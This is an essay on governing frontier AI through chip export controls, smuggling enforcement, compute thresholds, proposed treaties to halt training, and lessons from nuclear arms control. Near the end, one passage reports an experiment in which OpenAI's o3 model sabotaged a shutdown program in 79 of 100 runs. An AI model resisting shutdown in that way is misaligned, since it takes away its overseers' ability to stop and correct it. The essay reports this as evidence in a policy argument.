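The same distinction matters to people who want to stop frontier development. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that a halt would not require a ban on open weights. Current open models are not capable enough to start improving themselves without human help, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power for the necessary research. The author works for a company that serves open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't depend on open models being safe. A hospital could still need protection from hackers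 who use them, even if frontier development stopped.

A halt would become harder to enforce each year, however, because better training methods would keep reducing the computation needed to build models as capable as those it banned. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take fewer than Apertus did within three years. Progress might slow if the leading laboratories stopped their experiments, but if it did not, inspectors who began with a handful of companies would soon have to monitor universities as well.

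## Controlling chips and data centers, by one state or by treaty

Inspectors looking for a forbidden training project would start with the chips. People can copy a model's weights over the internet, but they have to buy advanced chips from a handful of companies and move them by truck, ship or plane. Belfield considers the supply chain for AI chips more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each sensitive product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

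Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the biggest training run of 2030 could use the equivalent of tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government could find a site that large from satellite pictures or power records.

Control over hardware cannot recall a published model, though it can limit how many copies of the model an organization is able to run.

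### What each control can detect

| Control | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export license | Who is buying a chip and where it is supposed to go | Later resale; chips already abroad |
| Reports by cloud providers | Which customers rent large amounts of computing | Companies that use their own chips |
| Chip location check | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it and for what |
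| Compute threshold | Which training projects a developer must report or stop | Efficient models; improvements after training |

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip replies with an answer that only it can produce. If the reply takes *t* seconds and signals travel through the cable at speed *v*, the chip is no farther away than

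d = v · t / 2.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location features to chips a manageable technical task and enforcing export controls a much messier problem. The check also works only on chips that have the feature, and an owner could refuse to install the software for it.

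A compute threshold uses the size of a training run as a rough guide to how dangerous the model might be. Officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, but they can estimate its size beforehand:

operations = N · s · u · t.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *s* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *t* the training time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on general-purpose models but not California's threshold of 10²⁶. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below California's threshold.

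### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened the rules with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chips, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips. In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200 chips (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Beijing also had to approve the imports.

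Other changes have made the controls stricter. In May the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies need licenses for advanced chips even when they operate outside China, as Wise explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips they were not allowed to buy. An October report in the South China Morning Post, relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), estimated China's rented computing abroad at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

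A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to serve Chinese-owned companies above a certain scale. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. By the formula above, that many would need 38 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore high enough for small projects but too low for training at the frontier. The rule counts linked data centers as one. Data centers already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

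The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classifies as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts American companies operating there if they file monthly reports, and also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to say that others wrote its own rule, and companies may wonder who will interpret it.

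Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to loosen. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The first would keep restrictions on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The second would ban selling China a class of ASML machines that the country still uses to make advanced chips.

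### Smuggling and the December hearing

A large share of China's AI computing power has probably arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court documents and press investigations to estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities detect. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received legally provide about 3 percent as much computing power as the smuggled chips.

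Trade records suggest that the amounts are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that Nvidia had deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He also told the committee that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI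 on American technology. Many opponents of export controls make this argument, which also suits Nvidia's business.

Senators most wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing them to China. McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not tell them. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire cites press reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of forbidden customers in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers. If so, a manufacturer's refusal to sell is a weak control unless somebody also tracks the chips it has already sold. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

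The controls have some effect. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that Nvidia had imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. High prices mean that Chinese buyers cannot get all the chips they want, but also make smuggling more profitable.

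Estimates of China's computing power vary with which chips are counted. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent of the world's total covers only chips that Chinese companies legally own. Its later analysis of customs and production data found that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those rented abroad, and estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about 14 percent of the 20 million it uses as a world total.

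### What weakens control over hardware

If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a country with a seventh of America's computing power could, after 13 months, train a model that would have required all of America's computing power at the start. Export controls have so far limited China's supply of chips much more than the abilities of its best models. A shortage of chips still limits how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve.

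Developers and users can also improve a model after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods, such as letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. With another such technique, a Qwen model of only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Users can also connect a model to tools, as Google did with Big Sleep, a system that searches for security flaws, or give it specialized data. The paper cites research in which such data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

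A threshold based on training compute misses all of these gains. Export controls miss fewer of them, because a model that reasons for longer needs more chips to answer the same number of questions. If a company doubles the tokens behind each answer, it can serve roughly half as many people with the same hardware. This limit won't much hinder an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

Developers can also train a model at several sites at once, as Google did with its first Gemini model in 2023. A few large sites owned by one company are still easy to find, but small scattered machines are not. In November 2024 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. According to its technical report, it was trained on a trillion tokens with up to 14 machines on three continents. Each machine had eight H100 chips. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six, a common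 rule of thumb, gives 6 × 10²² operations, about one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Scattered training was therefore well behind the frontier in 2024, but it already worked for models large enough to interest inspectors.

Chinese chip production has so far done little to weaken American controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei's output this year will be only 1 to 2 percent of America's, and puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips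 supply* (Shilov, 2026). Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These figures could change quickly if China learned to make advanced memory and the machines that print circuits, so controls on that equipment may matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips.

### Local votes on data centers

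American voters already exercise one form of control over AI hardware by opposing data centers near them. On November 3, 2026, they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. They sided against the data centers almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents were mostly worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

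A local ban on data centers can protect a town's water and air, but if the company builds in the next county and both places share a grid, the town's residents may still pay higher electricity prices. The ban does much less to influence how AI develops, because existing data centers keep running and the chips meant for the rejected site can go to another. It also doesn't distinguish between a data center that stores family photographs and one that trains frontier models.

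A town can refuse a data center without permission from Congress or an agreement with China, but local refusals would slow AI development only if they became so common that companies ran short of places with enough land and power. Companies might then build more data centers abroad, where American officials would find it harder to inspect them, although US export rules would still apply to the chips.

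### A treaty to halt frontier training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop frontier AI development everywhere by controlling chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and share its fear of human extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

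The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition and form its first executive council, which could later add other states with influence over AI. Countries that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face economic sanctions.

Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, would have been banned. The larger Apertus model was also above the limit, so Switzerland could keep using it but could not train another that size. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

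Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together, a quantity that would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of full speed, an unmonitored cluster of that size would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations, enough to break the rule on approval, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, enough to break the outright ban.

Governments would begin verification by searching for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would also track every new chip from the factory onward. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. At first, this would require continual physical access to the data centers, though tamper-resistant features on the chips could eventually replace some inspections.

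If a country outside the coalition tried to build superintelligence, members would first deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. They could then use diplomacy and sanctions, and finally other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues do not specify these other means, which could include the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on instead of a treaty.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit it would give up useful technology, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control superintelligence. They concede that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures.

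The treaty has become harder to apply since November 2025. Scher and colleagues designed it assuming that existing models were safe enough to leave in use. They warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Open models with advanced hacking abilities have since become available, and a limit on training would not affect them.

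### Verifying a ban on research

Any fixed limit on chips would gradually become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their limit of 16 unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall to about 5 after one year, and below a single chip after about two and a half years, to give the same protection. If the computing needed fell by a factor of six each year, the limit would drop below one chip in about 19 months. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider this wrong even if it were possible, and would instead forbid research that makes general AI models more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

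Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines whether countries could check that others were obeying a ban on such research. Much of the forbidden work would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need more chips to learn which ones work at scale, which makes them easier to find.

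The number of people to watch would also be manageable at first. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The paper lists 28 ways to check on them, their employers and their computers.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants |
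| Known AI organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, approval of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, limits on which models the chips can run |
| Spread of research tools | 3 | Keeping AI models that can do AI research out of circulation |

Some of these methods have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site at short notice, although no country has ever requested one. Others are doubtful, including lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.

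Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. The estimate may not hold if AI systems come to do most of the research, because copies of a program are harder to count than people and cannot be deterred by the threat of prison. However, monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring scientists.

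A ban on research would also affect people far outside the leading laboratories. Scher suggests that it might cover methods for training AI across machines in different places, because these methods could undermine the monitoring of chips. A graduate student trying to make such training cheaper might then be committing a crime.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield would let frontier development continue under supervision. He proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Like that agency, it would promote peaceful use and check that countries follow safety rules. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, begin by testing models, and later audit data centers.

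A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose domestic rules met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Governments would register each chip under an identity number, track its ownership and carry out random audits. Later chips might have built-in features to support these checks.

This plan gives countries a practical reason to take part, since they need the chips. It depends on the suppliers acting together and on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing power at a few large sites. It also offers little to a country that can make its own chips, so the plan would lose leverage over China as Huawei's chips improved.

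Britain has proposed an agreement that would be much easier to sign. In a speech on November 30, 2026, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always control AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

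The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so most of the countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines would take part, but Taiwan would not. A promise of human oversight is also hard for outsiders to verify, because a company can put a person in charge of a system that nobody understands. The Compact's provisions on incidents and independent checks could still help prepare for a stronger agreement, much like the transparency measures that Scher and colleagues would start with.

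### Whether arms control suits AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think all AI arms control treaties rest on a basic confusion. Arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to comply, and they think equal limits would help China catch up because it is behind. They want the United States to deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

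Dodge and Hochberg's point about the legal brief is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI. It is weaker against a treaty that limits training, because inspectors would not have to judge what a finished model wrote. They would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, which is difficult but may be possible with access to the hardware. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that anyone can inspect or limit computing time, yet their own policy requires the government to keep track of the same chips, including those already abroad. They cite smuggling as evidence that enforcement is weak, but smuggling is also a problem for their alternative.

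The more serious objection is that a country could cheat and gain a large advantage over those that had stopped. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for countries that distrust each other, and each country would keep using its own spies to check on the others. But Scher and colleagues cannot say how likely these checks would be to uncover a secret project.

One weakness of denying chips to rivals is that it does nothing to slow American laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown. They treat such behavior as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, but it is also a reason to worry about the country that builds it first.

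## Nuclear technology as a precedent

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from the control of nuclear technology, which the United States attempted in two ways in 1946. Congress created a state monopoly at home, which lasted eight years. The American government also offered to hand its bombs to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. A more modest system of inspections, which most countries joined after 1970, has lasted more than half a century.

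### The monopoly of 1946

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, so a country must either concentrate that kind, a process called enrichment, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. Both methods require large, expensive plants, so efforts to control nuclear weapons focused on those plants.

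Under the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a new Atomic Energy Commission owned every plant that could make enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all the fissile material in the country and had to compensate the previous owners. Companies could operate the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. Anyone who wanted to sell or export uranium ore needed a license. Researchers and doctors could get small amounts of fissile material, but never enough for a weapon. The Commission had to recall it from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose.

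The act also restricted all data about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissile material or weapons. The Commission could not exchange information about industrial uses with any other country until Congress was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed. This rule applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain developed its own bomb alone and tested it in October 1952.

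The monopoly was cheap to create because the government already owned nearly everything it covered. The army's Manhattan Project had built the bomb with public money, and the act transferred the project's property to the Commission. Private investors own the leading AI laboratories, so to create a similar monopoly over AI, the government would first have to buy them out at great expense.

Information proved harder to control than material. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of the Manhattan Project. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a Russian translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the passage removed from the second edition.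 Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed what was missing, so removing it drew their attention to the problem.

### Why Congress loosened the monopoly

By 1953 other countries were developing nuclear power stations. Attorney General Brownell (1957), in *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise*, explained that Britain and the Soviet Union were making great progress, and that foreign countries could profit from nuclear power sooner than the United States because their electricity cost more. The United States had no urgent need for new energy. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), its officials mainly feared losing prestige and influence. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the race. Jensen Huang makes a similar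 case for exporting AI chips. American companies also complained that secrecy kept them from developing reactors.

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under license and gave them access to much of the restricted data. By the end of 1956, more than 1,000 people and companies had permits to see it. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, President Eisenhower (1954) said the government could now also give allies some of the information they needed for their defense. Congress had given up much of its control over machines and knowledge, but weapons remained a state monopoly. The government also kept title to all fissile material, including the fuel in private reactors, which nobody could copy as they could the machines and knowledge.

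The government's nuclear monopoly had given a few contractors a head start, because only they had been able to see secret data and train specialists. To help newcomers, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to license every qualified applicant and to consult the attorney general about competition before granting a commercial license. For five years, the Commission could also let rivals use important new patents. A government that shared secret AI research with only a few laboratories might have to undo a similar advantage later.

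The 1954 act also gave the Commission conflicting duties. It had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from accidents. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all this and that the attempt gradually damaged public trust. In 1956, for example, the Commission let a group of electricity companies build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie although its safety advisers had reservations. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and made a separate regulator responsible for safety.

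### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to control the bomb. The State Department asked five consultants, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to prepare an American proposal. They completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in under two months. Most people call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the two officials who led the work.

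*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspections alone would fail if countries kept running their own enrichment plants. It proposed an international authority that would carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, both of which can be used to make fissile material. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using fuel from the authority.

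This would have made cheating easier to recognize. Because only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether its uranium was meant for peaceful purposes. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would get them all if the system collapsed. The consultants were too optimistic in expecting the authority to treat reactor fuel so that a country would need complex plants and a lot of time to make it usable in bombs. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, no treatment can make such fuel unusable for weapons, although people at the time believed one could.

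Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge and hand over its plants in stages. It would keep making bombs in the meantime, with no date set for it to stop. The State Department committee that supervised the consultants estimated that a country capable of building a bomb in five years might save up to a year with the information needed just to discuss the plan.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed the proposal substantially. Under his version, private companies would keep much of the mining, countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no government could veto, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan to ban the bomb first.

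| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining | International authority | Largely private companies, with licenses and inspections | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up in a late stage, with no fixed date | Given up in a late stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws; the veto remains |

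### Why the Soviet Union refused

In December 1946, the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council, so its abstention amounted to a rejection.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered little, although Baruch had made it his main issue, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war with or without a UN vote. The order of the steps mattered more. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could back out before then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

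Soviet leaders had reason to fear nuclear inspections. Inspectors who found every secret plant could have shown the United States where to bomb, and several American generals favored attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Less thorough inspections would have been safer for the Soviet Union but could have missed a secret program. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this conflict between openness and security a basic obstacle to arms control. An AI treaty would face it too, since inspectors who look closely enough to see what a data center is training may also learn how to copy or sabotage the work.

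Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. American support was also weak, partly because many officials expected their monopoly to last. Groves compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. One war plan assumed the United States would probably be the only nuclear power until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

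The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon 49 months after the first American test. That gap is about twelve times the average lag between closed and open-weight AI models, yet the American and Soviet governments did not manage to agree on international control in that time. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, which might have turned out differently if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945.

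### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. Five years later, governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts. The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it owns no mines or power stations. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

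The plans of the 1940s treated the growth of existing arsenals and the spread of bombs to new countries as one problem, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021). The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, dealt mainly with the spread, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but required members to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

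*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) cites researchers who argue that help with civilian nuclear power led some countries to build bombs they would not otherwise have built. An AI treaty that rewards members with advanced chips could similarly help them build what it forbids, since the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a forbidden model.

### How inspectors account for material

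Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator reports what the plant holds, what arrives and what leaves. The inspectors take their own measurements and calculate

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 101, then 9 kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the corresponding amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind that bombs use.

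At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the bundles of fuel rods. Plants that dissolve used fuel to extract plutonium are harder to check because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and visit often.

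Accounting for declared nuclear material does not reveal plants that a country keeps secret. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons program. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, and lets them collect dust samples, which can contain traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors who counted only declared AI chips would have the same difficulty detecting a secret data center.

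### Kennedy's warning and the record since

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In 2026 there are nine. Five are recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the others are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

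The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy was describing a danger, not making a precise forecast, and bombs are expensive. Many countries that could have built them, such as Japan and West Germany, had an American promise of protection. Trager considers such guarantees an important part of the system because they reassure countries that give up the weapon. Even so, the bomb was 18 years old when Kennedy spoke, and it has spread to only five more countries in the 63 years since.

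South Africa shows that a country can give up nuclear weapons. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993. Inspectors then compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the country's remaining uranium and found no sign that it had kept enough for a bomb. They could do this because a given amount of enriched uranium is in only one place at a time. If a company deleted a dangerous AI model, no inspector could be equally sure that nobody had kept a copy.

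North Korea shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal, largely because China objected. Baruch's concern about the veto was therefore more justified for a small country with a powerful ally than for the Soviet Union.

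In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to the European enrichment industry and took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used the designs in Pakistan's weapons program and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. Libya also bought plans for a bomb. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information existed as computer files, which made it easier to spread.

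Even with the designs, Libya had to assemble thousands of precise machines and run them for years to make a bomb, and it gave up the program in 2003 before it had enriched any significant amount of uranium. A stolen AI model is more useful than a stolen bomb design because the model's weights are the finished product.

### Frontier training and copied weights

Control over nuclear technology succeeded as far as it did because bombs need a scarce material, the plants that make it are large, and few besides governments could build them. Frontier AI training has most of these features, but copies of a trained model's weights have none.

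| Feature of nuclear technology | Frontier training | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Advanced chips from a few manufacturers | No scarce material to copy; only hardware to run the model |
| Large plants | Data centers that use as much power as a city | A file that may run on two desktop computers |
| Few actors, mostly governments | Few actors, mostly companies in two countries | Anyone who downloads the file |
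| A minimum quantity that physics keeps roughly constant | Computing needs that fall every year | No minimum |
| Material that inspectors can count | Chips that inspectors can count | Copies that nobody can count |

Frontier training differs most from bomb-making in the minimum quantity of input required. A bomb's core still takes kilograms of fissile material, so the IAEA can use the same thresholds for decades, but a limit on training compute could not stay fixed that long.

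Trager thinks the nuclear model can work for some AI. In the case of weapons that choose their targets without human direction, Trager says the software spreads easily by copying, but the hardware for large swarms of armed drones may require the resources of a major power. Under this model, a few countries would keep these weapons and have a reason to stop others from getting them, while the rest would receive security guarantees. Trager's reason is that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

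The nuclear record mostly supports the view that control is hard to regain once a technology has spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much more to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons than to disarm the five that already had them. It is therefore a better precedent for keeping frontier AI in a few hands than for a treaty that would halt it everywhere.

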